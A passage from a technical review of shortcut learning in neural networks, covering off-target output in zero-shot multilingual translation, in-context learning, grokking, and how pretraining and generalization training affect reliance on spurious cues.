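By step 600 the tag had some effect, since the same French sentence produced English words under one tag and a Chinese character under the other. But the shortcut relies on the source language, and the output at that step seems to have depended very little on the source sentence, including its language. The early dip may therefore have occurred because the model had learned neither the shortcut nor how to translate.

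The later samples are more informative. At step 50,000, the model translated the sentence well into Chinese, but at step 100,000 it translated it well into English instead, so it had evidently been able to do the task and then stopped. However, this is only one sentence, and its translation was already half English at step 10,000, which looks more like fluctuation than a steady decline. The tag still had some influence at the end, since the model wrote "Northern Lights" with the English tag and "boreal aurores" with the Chinese tag, both in English sentences.

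Gu and colleagues provide better evidence of a decline, because they tracked zero-shot BLEU, which does not rise when a model writes nonsense in the right language. In several of their training runs, zero-shot BLEU rose and then fell while the trained directions were still improving. In a Russian-to-Chinese example from United Nations documents, the model first learned to write Chinese, then mixed in English words, and finally wrote only English.

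Step 20,000 is only a fifth of the way through Wang and colleagues' run, so "late" is also relative. The training set has 5 million sentence pairs, which the model sees in both directions, and each step covers about 65,000 tokens. If sentences average 30 tokens, one pass through the data takes roughly 4,600 steps, which puts step 600 about an eighth of the way through the first pass and step 20,000 after about four passes. The instability was therefore clear after a few passes, once the model could translate.

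The timing also depends on the training settings. When Gu and colleagues raised the batch size from 2,400 to 9,600 tokens per direction, French-to-German translation failed completely after a small number of steps. Each step then covered four times as much text, which explains some of the difference, but the model with the smaller batch was also more stable. Gu and colleagues suggest that any setting that makes translation easier to learn also makes it easier to tie the output language to the source language. Li and colleagues also found less shortcut bias with smaller batches on coloured digits. They argue that the randomness of small batches helps the network leave the shortcut, but their proof assumes that separate parts of the network handle colour and shape.

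The translation shortcut keeps growing after the model already picks the right language on nearly every training example, possibly because cross-entropy loss continues to fall as the model becomes more confident in correct answers. When the source is French and the target is English, the tag and the source language both indicate English. Relying on both can raise the model's confidence further, and no training example penalises it for relying on the source. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues tested this explanation.

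The order of learning in translation is therefore less of an exception than it first appears, because the intended cue, the tag, may also be the more available one. The model needs the tag from the start, since nothing else separates English-to-French from English-to-German, and the tag is a single token that is easy to read. The source language becomes a useful cue only once the decoder uses the encoder's output.

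### General solutions that disappear

The same kind of reversal is clearer in studies of in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from the examples in its input without changing its parameters. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where each state depends only on the one before it. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

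One strategy, which works for any chain, is to count what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. If state 7 followed state 3 six times out of ten, the model gives state 7 a probability of about 0.6 the next time state 3 appears. The other strategy is to recognise which of the training chains produced the sequence and look up its memorised table. This works on new sequences from the training chains but fails on new chains, so it counts as a shortcut under Geirhos and colleagues' definition.

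Which strategy the model ended up with depended on the number of chains in the training set:

- With few chains, it memorised them and never learned to count transitions.
- With an intermediate number, it learned to count transitions, then gradually switched to memorised tables.
- With many chains, it learned to count transitions and kept doing so.

In the intermediate case, the model went through three stages. It began with a crude rule that ignored the current state and predicted from how often each state had appeared. Then it abruptly learned the general strategy. With more training, its loss on the training chains kept falling while its predictions for new chains got worse. Researchers can therefore find evidence in the same run that the model learns simple rules first and that it learns the shortcut late, depending on when they look.

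The general strategy lasted longer when there were more chains to memorise. Gibson and colleagues estimate that its lifetime is proportional to 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of chains and K₂ is the number above which the strategy is permanent. Halving K₂ − K would therefore make the strategy last four times as long. They suggest that above K₂ the model can't reliably store and retrieve the tables.

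The comparison with translation is limited because the shortcut improves predictions much less in clean translation data, where the tag already determines the output language. Memorised tables predict their training data better than counting does, because the model can identify a familiar chain from a short stretch of sequence, while counting needs a longer one. Switching to them therefore lowers the training loss.

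A simple solution can also be the one that disappears. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a transformer sees up to 50 examples, each an input x with its answer y = w · x, and must predict the answer for a new x. The hidden vector w has ten components and changes from one sequence to the next. In training, w always lies within some angle of a fixed direction v.

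When the angle was 45°, the model seemed to begin by using only the part of x that lies along v. Its early training loss matched that of a second model trained on inputs containing only that part. Using this part alone is a decent approximation, since it accounts for at least half of the variance in y. Later, the first model's loss fell further as it learned to use the other directions too.

Models trained on angles below about 120° did not learn the general rule. Even after training had converged, they still did badly on vectors far outside the training range. A model that leaves one shortcut can move to another that fits better. When the training range was wider than about 120°, the models did well on vectors in every direction, including those they had never seen.

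### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data, does badly on held-out data for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes. Power and colleagues first documented it in 2022. A common example is addition modulo a prime number. The network first memorizes the entries of the addition table that it is trained on. Much later in training, it starts to get the missing entries right, because it has learned to represent numbers as something like positions on a clock face, where addition becomes rotation.

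The memorised table is not a shortcut in the usual sense, because it fails an ordinary held-out test. But grokking still shows that a network can replace one solution with another after its training accuracy has stopped changing, so a low training error does not guarantee that the model has settled on its final rule.

Grokking also differs from the sudden drops in Gopalani and Hu's experiments. Their models received new examples at every step, so they had no fixed training set to memorise, and accuracy on training and test data rose together.

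### A proposed law for the delay

Can anyone predict how long a network will take to abandon a shortcut? Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose a formula that covers both grokking and shortcuts. They assume that a network can fit the training data with either a shortcut or a "structured" solution that uses the real features, and that the shortcut needs larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, so the network should eventually have to give up the shortcut. The predicted delay is

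T = Θ( (1/γ) · log(V_sc / V_st) ),

where V_sc and V_st are the squared sizes of the weights in the shortcut and structured solutions, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". For plain gradient descent, γ is the learning rate η times the weight decay coefficient λ.

The formula follows from how weight decay shrinks the weights when the network fits the data perfectly. The loss then has no gradient, so only weight decay changes the weights. Ignoring noise, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − 2ηλ and their squared size by (1 − 2ηλ)². With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the squared size falls by about 0.04% per step, so it takes about 5,800 steps to shrink tenfold. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay. Closing a hundredfold gap in squared size takes only twice as long as closing a tenfold gap, because the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio.

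The proof has a gap, however. It assumes the loss has zero gradient until the squared size of the weights falls to V_st. By definition, no shortcut solution has a squared size below V_sc, so once the weights shrink past that point, the network has left the shortcut region and the loss may have a gradient again. The proof also shows only that the weights reach the size of the structured solution, not that the network has learned it.

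The paper is also inconsistent about which solution has the larger weights. The definition makes V_sc larger than V_st, and the logarithm in the formula would otherwise be negative. But a later remark, citing the same assumption, gives the shortcut the smaller weights to explain why the network finds it first. The discussion of large language models also reverses the order. If the definition is right, a network that starts with small weights should reach the size of the structured solution first, which undermines that part of the explanation. The remark's other arguments, such as simplicity bias, don't depend on the order.

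The required order doesn't always hold either. In Puli and colleagues' linear experiment, the solution that relied on the shortcut had the smaller weights, so weight decay would favour it.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a coloured border that matched the class on 95% of the training images. Truong and Truong trained a small network with seven strengths of weight decay (λ) and tested it on images without borders. The delay should have been proportional to 1/λ, but it was not (they report a correlation of −0.43).

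The accuracy results on this network don't support the theory well. Under the theory, intermediate weight decay should work best, because weak decay leaves the network on the shortcut and strong decay stops it from learning. A figure caption describes accuracy as peaking at intermediate strengths, but the text reports 58–69% with weak decay, 55–58% with intermediate decay and 26–44% with strong decay. The accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-18, did peak at the middle of three strengths, at 69.8% compared with 60.0% and 49.5% for the other two.

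Shrinking weights were a poor sign that a network had dropped the shortcut. In two versions of ResNet-18 with different normalisation layers, the weights shrank by 66% and 67%, but one version scored 78.1% on images without borders and the other 50.5%. Truong and Truong accept that shrinkage alone is not enough.

On photographs of birds, accuracy on the worst-scoring group stayed between about 7% and 9% at every strength of weight decay. On celebrity faces, it fell slightly as weight decay increased, from 89.1% to 87.0%. Truong and Truong explain these failures by adding a condition that the size of the weights must cleanly separate the two solutions. They added it in response to their experiments, so those experiments are weak evidence for it. They report a fit with R² above 0.97 for modular arithmetic, but leave the full evidence to another paper.

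The most robust result may be the one that needs the formula least. As the border became a better guide to the class, accuracy on images without borders fell:

| Training images with the matching border colour (%) | Accuracy without borders (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 78.2 |
| 80 | 74.8 |
| 95 | 58.5 |
| 100 | 10.2 |

With a perfect match, the network scored no better than chance, as the gradient argument from the logistic example predicts. Weight decay may well affect when networks abandon shortcuts, but the formula can't yet predict the timing outside modular arithmetic. None of these tests involved language, and in translation models shift towards the shortcut during training, which still needs explaining.

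### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores best on validation data. In translation, the validation data normally covers the same directions as the training data. Quality on those directions keeps improving, so this method tends to pick a late checkpoint, when zero-shot translation may already have declined. Zero-shot quality also fluctuates, so it may differ a lot between neighbouring checkpoints with almost the same validation score.

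Gu and colleagues designed a selection score that needs no reference translations for the zero-shot directions. For a validation sentence x in language i with a correct translation y in language j, the score is

log p(y | x, j) + (1/M) Σₖ log q(ŷₖ | k).

The first term is the usual validation score on a trained direction. For the second, the translation model translates x into each of the M languages k that were never paired with language i in training, producing ŷₖ. A separate language model q, which receives the tag for language k but not the source sentence, then measures how probable ŷₖ is as text in language k. The selected checkpoint is the one with the highest total summed over the validation set.

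If the model answers a request for German with "Put it on four plates", the language model gives that sentence a low probability as German, and the checkpoint loses points. (The paper divides by K − |S| instead of M, where K + 1 is the number of languages and S is the set of trained directions. With four languages centred on English, this would be 3 − 6, so the authors presumably meant an average over the untrained languages.)

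Both terms are necessary. A developer who looked only at the off-target ratio in Wang and colleagues' run would prefer the step 600 checkpoint, which outputs a repeated Chinese character, to the finished model. Such a checkpoint can't translate in the trained directions either, so the first term rules it out. Because q doesn't take the source as input, a fluent German sentence with the wrong meaning can still do well on the second term.

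A direct check is better where reference translations exist. Wang and colleagues used Flores, a test collection with the same sentences in 101 languages. With it, developers can measure BLEU and the off-target ratio in every direction between those languages. Choosing a checkpoint this way means the zero-shot directions are no longer entirely unseen during development, but it takes far less parallel text than training on them would.

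## Does pretraining make shortcuts worse or better?

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large amount of general text, instead of training one from random weights for their task. What the model learned in pretraining can favour either the intended rule or the shortcut. In natural language inference, pretrained models rely less on word overlap than models trained from scratch. But in English-centric translation, a pretrained model produced text in the wrong language far more often than one trained from scratch.

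### Translation models that start from mBART50

Wang and colleagues trained their translation models both from random weights and from mBART50, a pretrained model that covers 50 languages. Both versions used the same architecture and translation data. mBART50 had been pretrained by denoising, which meant restoring sentences with hidden or reordered words.

In the table, the first number in each pair is for training from scratch and the second is for training from mBART50.

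| Centric language | BLEU, trained directions | BLEU, zero-shot | Off-target ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.4 → 38.1 | 15.5 → 2.9 | 36.2 → 94.8 |
| German | 30.0 → 30.6 | 24.7 → 2.7 | 8.1 → 95.4 |
| French | 33.5 → 34.2 | 24.2 → 10.5 | 6.8 → 33.6 |
| Romanian | 30.7 → 31.1 | 19.8 → 9.0 | 23.6 → 72.6 |
| Japanese | 28.8 → 29.8 | 19.0 → 14.7 | 23.5 → 49.7 |
| Chinese | 28.7 → 29.4 | 26.1 → 21.7 | 4.3 → 21.3 |

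Pretraining slightly improved translation in the trained directions but made zero-shot translation worse on all six datasets. A developer who tested only the trained directions would conclude that pretraining had helped. When English was the central language, nearly all zero-shot translations came out in English. When Chinese was the central language, the harm was much smaller, but the off-target ratio still rose fivefold.

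A model's ratio when trained from scratch does not reliably predict how much pretraining will raise it. The German-centric model went from one of the lower ratios to the highest, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. The increase also varied on larger English-centric datasets. The ratio rose from 27.6% to 91.4% on a dataset with 16 languages, and from 38.3% to 58.6% on a noisy one with 50.

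Changes that help a model trained from scratch help less after pretraining. On the six-language English-centric data, using only a target-language tag, placed in the encoder, nearly eliminated wrong-language output in the model trained from scratch. In the pretrained model, the same change reduced the share of output in the wrong language only from 95.6% to 38.0%. Removing a residual connection left the pretrained model's share at 92.6%.

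### From copying to English

Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to denoising. In that task, the output is always in the source language, so a language tag adds no information beyond what the source text provides. A model can therefore learn to output the source language regardless of the tag.

mBART50 had learned exactly that. Given French sentences, it wrote French every time, whether the tag was for French, German or English, or absent. After fine-tuning on English-centric data, it wrote English every time under the same four conditions. The model trained from scratch at least followed the German tag in 60% of cases.

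Under both habits, the model ignores the tag when the source is not English. Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes it easy to switch from one habit to the other, because fine-tuning only has to replace "write the source language" with "write English" and doesn't have to teach the model to use the tag for French input.

Their sample translations show the change happening within 700 training steps. They used the same French sentence about the northern lights that they gave the model trained from scratch.

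| Step | French to English | French to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The French sentence, copied | The French sentence, copied |
| 200 | Half French, half English | Slightly reworded French |
| 300 to 500 | Fluent English about "boring auroras" | Fluent Chinese, with a sunset instead of an aurora |
| 600 | The tag for English, repeated | The tag for English, repeated |
| 700 | Fluent English | The same English sentence |

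At step 600 the model collapsed. BLEU fell to zero and the off-target ratio reached 100% in both the trained and zero-shot directions. Wrong-language outputs were mostly in the source language before the collapse and mostly in English afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest this switch as one possible reason for the collapse.

There is good evidence that starting with mBART50 did harm, and that the tag had no effect on French input before or after fine-tuning. But it is still a conjecture that the model's early habit of copying caused its later habit of writing English. The samples from steps 300 to 500 fit this poorly, because the model wrote Chinese when asked for Chinese. It had apparently begun to use the tag for French input and then stopped, a stage that would not occur if the model had switched directly from copying to English. These samples cover only one sentence, but Wang and colleagues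 use that sentence to illustrate the transition.

The collapse may also have happened simply because training became unstable. A model that answers every request with a repeated tag has temporarily lost the ability to translate, which is a bigger failure than choosing the wrong language. The learning rate was still rising at that point, since its warm-up lasted 10,000 steps.

Another possibility is that pretraining speeds up a drift that would happen anyway. Gu and colleagues linked the drift to training settings that make translation easier to learn, and pretraining also makes it easier. But speed alone doesn't easily explain the final numbers, because the model trained from scratch was still at about 36% after 100,000 steps, while the pretrained one stayed high from soon after the collapse.

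The most useful evidence comes from the datasets with two centric languages, where the tag is no longer redundant. Starting from mBART50 did no harm there. The off-target ratio was between 0.1% and 0.4%, and zero-shot BLEU was 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than without pretraining. A model can evidently unlearn copying when the fine-tuning data penalise it.

Denoising is not harmful in itself. In *Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation*, it improved zero-shot translation when the model learned it alongside translation, because the model still needed the tag to determine the output language. In mBART50's pretraining, German input always led to German output, so the model could ignore the tag.

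### Pretraining the decoder to follow the tag

Gu and colleagues got the opposite result with a different kind of pretraining. Before translation training, they trained the decoder alone as a multilingual language model. They replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder had to predict each sentence from the target tag and the words written so far. At the first word, only the tag indicates which language to use. They wanted to strengthen the link between the requested language and the output language before the model could learn to rely on the source language.

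This stage lasted 20,000 steps and used the target sentences of the translation data, so the model saw no extra text.

| Dataset | Zero-shot BLEU without decoder pretraining | With it | Translating through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl | 29.4 | 32.6 | 31.5 |
| IWSLT | 17.0 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| United Nations documents | 15.0 | 30.6 | 37.6 |

The last column gives the better of two ways of translating in two steps. Average BLEU on the trained directions changed by only −0.1 to +1.3 points. The largest gain was from Russian to Chinese, where BLEU rose from 14.9 to 43.3, but from Chinese to Russian it rose only from 12.8 to 19.9. Decoder pretraining also kept French-to-German translation stable with the large batch size that otherwise made it fail.

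Pretraining helped even where the source language fully determined the output language. On the Europarl data with only Spanish–English and French–German pairs, Spanish-to-French translation rose from 27.5 to 37.1 BLEU. The model can fit those translation data without using the tag, so the benefit must have carried over from the first stage.

Gu and colleagues did not report off-target ratios for the pretrained models, and some of the gain may come from a decoder that produces better sentences. Their experiment also differs from Wang and colleagues' in model size, the amount of pretraining text and whether the encoder was pretrained. The contrast fits the idea that the tag's role in pretraining matters, but the comparison is not controlled.

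### Learning from rare conflicting cases

In classification, pretraining can help a model learn from a few cases that conflict with the shortcut. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They also trained models to judge whether two questions are paraphrases, and tested those on PAWS, where the two questions share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. All figures are accuracies in percent.

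| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

Pretraining helped on HANS, and larger models and more pretraining text helped further. RoBERTa was pretrained on about ten times as much text as BERT. There was almost no gain on PAWS.

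To find out where the HANS gain came from, Tu and colleagues removed MNLI training pairs whose answer is not "follows", starting with those that had the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower their HANS scores. The pretrained models had therefore learned from MNLI examples that contradict the shortcut, rather than bringing a general resistance to it from pretraining.

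Only 727 of those pairs have complete overlap, while 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs. The models probably also learned from pairs where most but not all of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise.

These lessons also took longer to learn. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when the validation score levelled off, as is usual, would have lost much of the improvement on HANS.

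Models seem to need more conflicting cases to do well on PAWS than they get from the training question pairs, which include only 247 non-paraphrases with identical words. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, even with almost 12,000 examples. HANS is generated from a few templates, while PAWS sentences are longer and have more complex grammar.

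A pretrained translator has no such cases to learn from in clean English-centric data, however quickly it could learn from them.

### Making the intended feature easier to use

BERT's failures on HANS are surprising because its internal representations contain the information it needed to reject the swapped sentences. A small classifier can extract who did what to whom from these representations with over 90% accuracy. The extractability account of Lovering and colleagues would explain the failures if word overlap is even easier to extract.

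In one of their datasets, the intended rule is that a verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut is that the noun just before the verb is singular. The two conflict in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman", which is ungrammatical although "lawyer" is singular. The easier it is to extract the real subject after pretraining, the fewer such cases the model should need to learn the rule. BERT and T5 did well across the whole test set, while a recurrent model that started with only pretrained word vectors struggled on many of the tasks.

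In a later summary of the work, Lovering and colleagues note that they had not shown that the link between extractability and use is causal. They suggest changing extractability deliberately, for example by training a model on parsing first.

During pretraining, a model can also learn to recognise a feature before it starts to prefer it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes experiments in which RoBERTa models learned from sentences that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. The models acquired the grammatical features early in pretraining, but preferred them over surface features only after much more data.

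Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out how a preference can carry over in a very simple network. The weight on each input feature is a first-layer weight times a second-layer weight (with separate pathways for positive and negative weights). Fine-tuning keeps the first layer from pretraining and resets the second layer to a fixed value γ. Of all the weightings that fit the fine-tuning data, training then finds the one with the smallest total penalty, and a feature's penalty is lower the larger this quantity is:

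s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ².

Here β is the feature's weight at the end of pretraining and c is the overall scale of the weights at the very start. The number λ lies between −1 and 1 and is higher when the first layer starts larger than the second.

If two features always have equal values in the fine-tuning data, minimising the penalty divides the weight between them in proportion to s. With c = 0.1, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a feature that had weight 1 after pretraining has s ≈ 2.2 and an unused feature has s = 0.4, so the first gets about 5.5 times as much weight. Setting γ to 1 lowers the ratio to 2.3. If λ is −1, s equals γ² for every feature, so pretraining does not affect the split.

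The formula favours whichever feature pretraining used, whether that is the intended feature or the shortcut. Anguita and colleagues confirmed in experiments on image networks and transformers that the initial scale of the weights affects how well fine-tuned models generalize, but they did not study shortcuts.

Pretraining can also leave the intended feature at a disadvantage. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that networks actively suppress features they don't use for their training task, in some cases even features that perfectly predict the label, and a later task may need one of those features. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), researchers trained classifiers on the representations of networks that had already learned an easy and a hard feature. When the two features were equally and highly predictive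 of the new label, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

### The LEGO experiments

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, come closer to a causal test, because they gave a network part of what pretraining provides and left out the rest. In their task, the input is a shuffled list of assignments such as

a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = +b.

The model has to give the value of every variable. The intended rule is to follow the chain: a is 1, so b is −1, c is −1 and d is 1.

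The last variable in the chain is easy to spot because it appears only once, and there is a shortcut for finding its value. The value is 1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. The example has two minus signs, and d is 1. The shortcut fails if the chain branches. In a = +1; b = −a; c = −a, there are two minus signs but c is −1.

With chains of 12 variables, BERT trained from random weights learned to predict the last variable before almost all the others, which suggests that it was counting minus signs. Later in training, its accuracy on that variable dropped and then recovered along with the rest, as if the model had stopped using the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on only the first five variables, and on the first five plus the last. The extra labels made the models worse at the untrained variables in between, even though they only added information.

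Pretrained BERT learned the last variable at the same time as the others or later. It also generalized better than the model trained from scratch. When training covered only the first six variables, the model trained from scratch did somewhat better than chance on the seventh and failed on those after it, while the pretrained model did far better on the later variables after fewer passes through the data.

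Ordinary text contains no such puzzles, so it is not obvious why pretraining should help. Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens made no difference, which suggests that the benefit does not come from BERT having already learned what these symbols mean. Zhang and colleagues then looked at BERT's attention heads, the parts of each layer that control which tokens it draws information from. Before any fine-tuning, some heads already linked each token to other copies of itself, and others linked it to its neighbours. The task needs the first kind to find where else b occurs and the second to carry a value across "b = −a".

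To test this, they took a randomly initialised BERT and trained two heads in every layer to imitate these patterns on sequences of random tokens rather than real text. When they then trained the model on the puzzles, it recovered much of the benefit of pretraining and avoided the shortcut.

The imitation experiment shows that these attention patterns are enough to produce most of the benefit. It does not prove that pretrained BERT gets its benefit the same way, although the patterns are visible in its attention heads. The evidence that models count minus signs is also indirect, because it comes from the order in which they learn the variables. Accuracy varied a lot between runs, but pretraining helped in all three runs the paper shows.

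Pretraining can provide a better starting point just by giving the weights a suitable size. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) tested this by shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Shuffling removed much of the benefit on two of the tasks, including addition, so the arrangement matters for those tasks.

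### Preferences that fine-tuning can reverse

How much pretraining strengthens an attention pattern also depends on how useful the pattern is for predicting ordinary text. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained Llama and Qwen models a string and a query character, and asked for the character just after or just before the query in the string. For the string "k 4 m 7 p" and the query "m", the character after is 7 and the character before is 4. A theory of which tasks transformers can learn and generalize to longer inputs predicts no difference between the two versions. But every model tested was better at finding the character after the query, and better at copying a string forwards than backwards.

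The cause seems to be an imbalance between two kinds of attention head. Induction heads find an earlier copy of the current token and retrieve the token after it, which is useful for predicting text. Anti-induction heads retrieve the token before it. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled the induction heads, forward copying failed but backward copying was almost unaffected. Disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect.

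Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each task largely removed the difference. Training on backward copying strengthened the weaker heads. As with mBART50 and two centric languages, training on new data overrode a preference from pretraining when that data required different behavior.

After being fine-tuned on inputs of up to 100 characters, the model remained perfectly accurate on inputs up to twice as long for tasks that are extendable under the theory. Its accuracy still fell on other tasks, such as finding what followed the last of several copies of the query. Larger pretrained models showed a related weakness when copying passages of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-like text. Almost all their errors began at tokens that had more than one possible successor in the passage, where finding an earlier copy of the token doesn't determine what comes next. Pretraining therefore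 changed which operations were readily available, but did not remove the limits of the architecture. The fine-tuning evidence comes from one model, and only from runs in which the training loss reached zero.

### When pretraining has already seen the test

Some apparent gains come from tests that are no longer out-of-distribution for a pretrained model. COGS, a test in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas, restricts where certain words appear in training. For example, "hedgehog" might appear once in training, as the subject of a sentence, and then as an object in the test. A model should succeed only if it has learned how the parts of a sentence combine, rather than tying the word to its position.

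T5, a model pretrained on a huge collection of web text, scored 83% on this test, but that text almost certainly contains "hedgehog" as an object. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) replaced the restricted words with either made-up strings confirmed to be absent from T5's pretraining text, such as "bahufowu", or new tokens whose vectors T5 had never used.

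| Restricted words | Accuracy on the generalization test (%) |
|---|---|
| Real English words | 83 |
| Made-up strings | 64–69 |
| New tokens, random vectors | 32 |
| New tokens, average or unused vectors | 6 |

Scores on ordinary held-out sentences stayed above 99% throughout. With made-up strings, the model lost 14 to 19 points, an estimate of how much earlier exposure had inflated its score.

The much larger drop with new tokens is harder to interpret. About 97% of the model's answers to the word-related questions contained at least one new token, so it was able to produce them. It also did much better when a new token appeared in its familiar position than in a new one (79% versus 37% with random vectors), so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failure. Still, a new vector may be unlike anything the pretrained layers normally receive, while T5 splits a made-up string into pieces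 already in its vocabulary. Made-up strings are therefore the fairer test of how T5 would handle an unfamiliar word in practice.

With new tokens, pretraining was a net disadvantage. A small T5 scored 75% with no pretraining and 28% with full pretraining. Accuracy did not decline steadily in between. It was 52% after pretraining on 50 million tokens, 79% after 100 million and 72% after a billion. The fully pretrained model had also learned from a different collection of text, so it differed in more than the amount of data. Kim and colleagues found a weak negative correlation overall (−0.29, p = 0.07).

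### A possible reconciliation

Pretraining may help when it makes the intended feature more available, and harm when it teaches the model a mapping that ignores the input on which the intended rule depends. This hypothesis would explain much of the evidence above, but it is an inference from those experiments, not a result from any one of them.

The clearest support is in LEGO, where giving the model the right attention patterns was enough to steer it away from the shortcut. The two translation experiments also fit. Zero-shot translation improved when Gu and colleagues' pretraining made the decoder depend on the tag, and got worse when denoising let mBART50 ignore the tag.

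As stated, however, the hypothesis wrongly predicts harm on data with two centric languages, because mBART50 also starts out ignoring the tag there. It needs the further condition that the fine-tuning data never penalise the old mapping. Tu and colleagues' results also suggest that this condition matters, since pretrained models avoided the word-overlap shortcut only while MNLI still contained enough counterexamples.

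Even with that condition, the hypothesis doesn't explain some results. The same pretrained model ended with an off-target ratio of 21.3% when Chinese was at the centre and 95.4% when German was, although the tag was equally redundant in both datasets. The correct Chinese output between steps 300 and 500 is also hard to explain if the model simply kept ignoring the tag. And T5's trouble with new tokens doesn't obviously involve either a more available intended feature or an ignored input.

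A direct test would pretrain two copies of one model on the same text for the same number of steps. For one copy, the output language would depend on the tag, for instance because the training data mixes sentences to restore with sentences to translate. For the other, the output would always be in the source language. Researchers would then fine-tune both copies on the same English-centric data. If the hypothesis is right, the first copy would write English less often than the second when asked for another language.

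## What happens when the examples that teach the shortcut are removed?

In English-centric translation data, the examples that teach the shortcut are easy to identify because they have English as the target, such as French to English. Wang and colleagues left these examples out of the last part of training, a method they call generalization training. Wrong-language output fell sharply, even in models that started from mBART50.

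### Generalization training

The method divides a run of N steps into two phases:

1. For the first N − G steps, train on all the data as usual.
2. For the last G steps, train only on examples that go from the centric language into another language. Restart the learning rate at the beginning of this phase, raising it over the first 0.3G steps to a maximum of 0.0003.

On the six-language datasets, N was 100,000 and G was 10,000, so the method changed only the last tenth of training.

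In English-centric training, every source sentence in the second phase is in English. The source language then carries no information about the output language, so I(i;z) drops from 1 bit to zero. With five equally common target languages, identifying the right one takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which only the tag provides. English also stops appearing as an output. When Wang and colleagues gave the model non-English sentences without a target tag, its output shifted from English towards other languages as the second phase went on.

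But the second phase contains no French sources either, so no example directly teaches the model to follow the tag when the input is French. The method relies on the model's tendency to forget what it learned from data it no longer sees, and on the model applying to French input what it has learned about tags from English input. The first phase is still necessary because the model learns to read French there.

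In the table, each pair of numbers compares ordinary training with generalization training.

| Training data | Start | Off-target ratio (%) | BLEU, zero-shot | BLEU, trained directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six datasets with different centres | Scratch | 13.9 → 1.2 | 21.0 → 25.2 | 31.4 → 30.9 |
| | mBART50 | 59.3 → 2.3 | 11.2 → 25.3 | 32.0 → 31.5 |
| 16 languages, English-centric | Scratch | 27.6 → 1.6 | 15.5 → 22.2 | 35.0 → 34.8 |
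| | mBART50 | 91.4 → 2.3 | 3.0 → 22.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 |
| 50 languages, English-centric, noisy | Scratch | 38.3 → 11.4 | 9.8 → 15.9 | 29.5 → 29.2 |
| | mBART50 | 58.6 → 13.4 | 7.0 → 16.7 | 30.0 → 29.9 |

The small losses on the trained directions came mainly from translation into the centric language, which the second phase leaves out. (The two starting ratios in the six-dataset average look slightly too low. The paper's results for the individual datasets average 17.4% and 61.6%, which would make the improvement larger.)

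The pretrained models started far behind the ones trained from scratch at zero-shot translation, but ended up just as good. They are very unlikely to have learned to translate French into Chinese in 10,000 steps of training that included no French sentences. They could probably do it already, but the ability didn't show because they were producing output in the wrong language.

Results improved less on the 50-language dataset, probably because generalization training keeps its faulty examples, which pair English sentences with English "translations" tagged as another language. Similarly, a smaller model's off-target ratio fell from 36.1% to 1.8% on clean six-language data, but only from 45.0% to 13.3% on a noisy collection of 100 languages. These datasets also differ in the number of languages, so noise may not fully explain the difference.

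For a model trained from scratch on the six-language English-centric data, moving the target tag to the encoder works almost as well as generalization training (1.8% against 1.5%), and combining the two lowers the figure to 0.2%. For the pretrained model, generalization training works much better than moving the tag (4.4% against 38.0%).

### Was it the removal?

The second phase changes the learning rate as well as the data. Wang and colleagues restarted the learning rate to help the model move away from the solution it had reached, so the restart might account for some of the improvement. They do not report a control that restarts the learning rate but keeps all the data.

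In the closest available experiment, the second phase kept some of the examples translated into English. The fewer it kept, the lower the off-target ratio. In the pretrained model, however, keeping even 0.1% of them left the problem almost unfixed.

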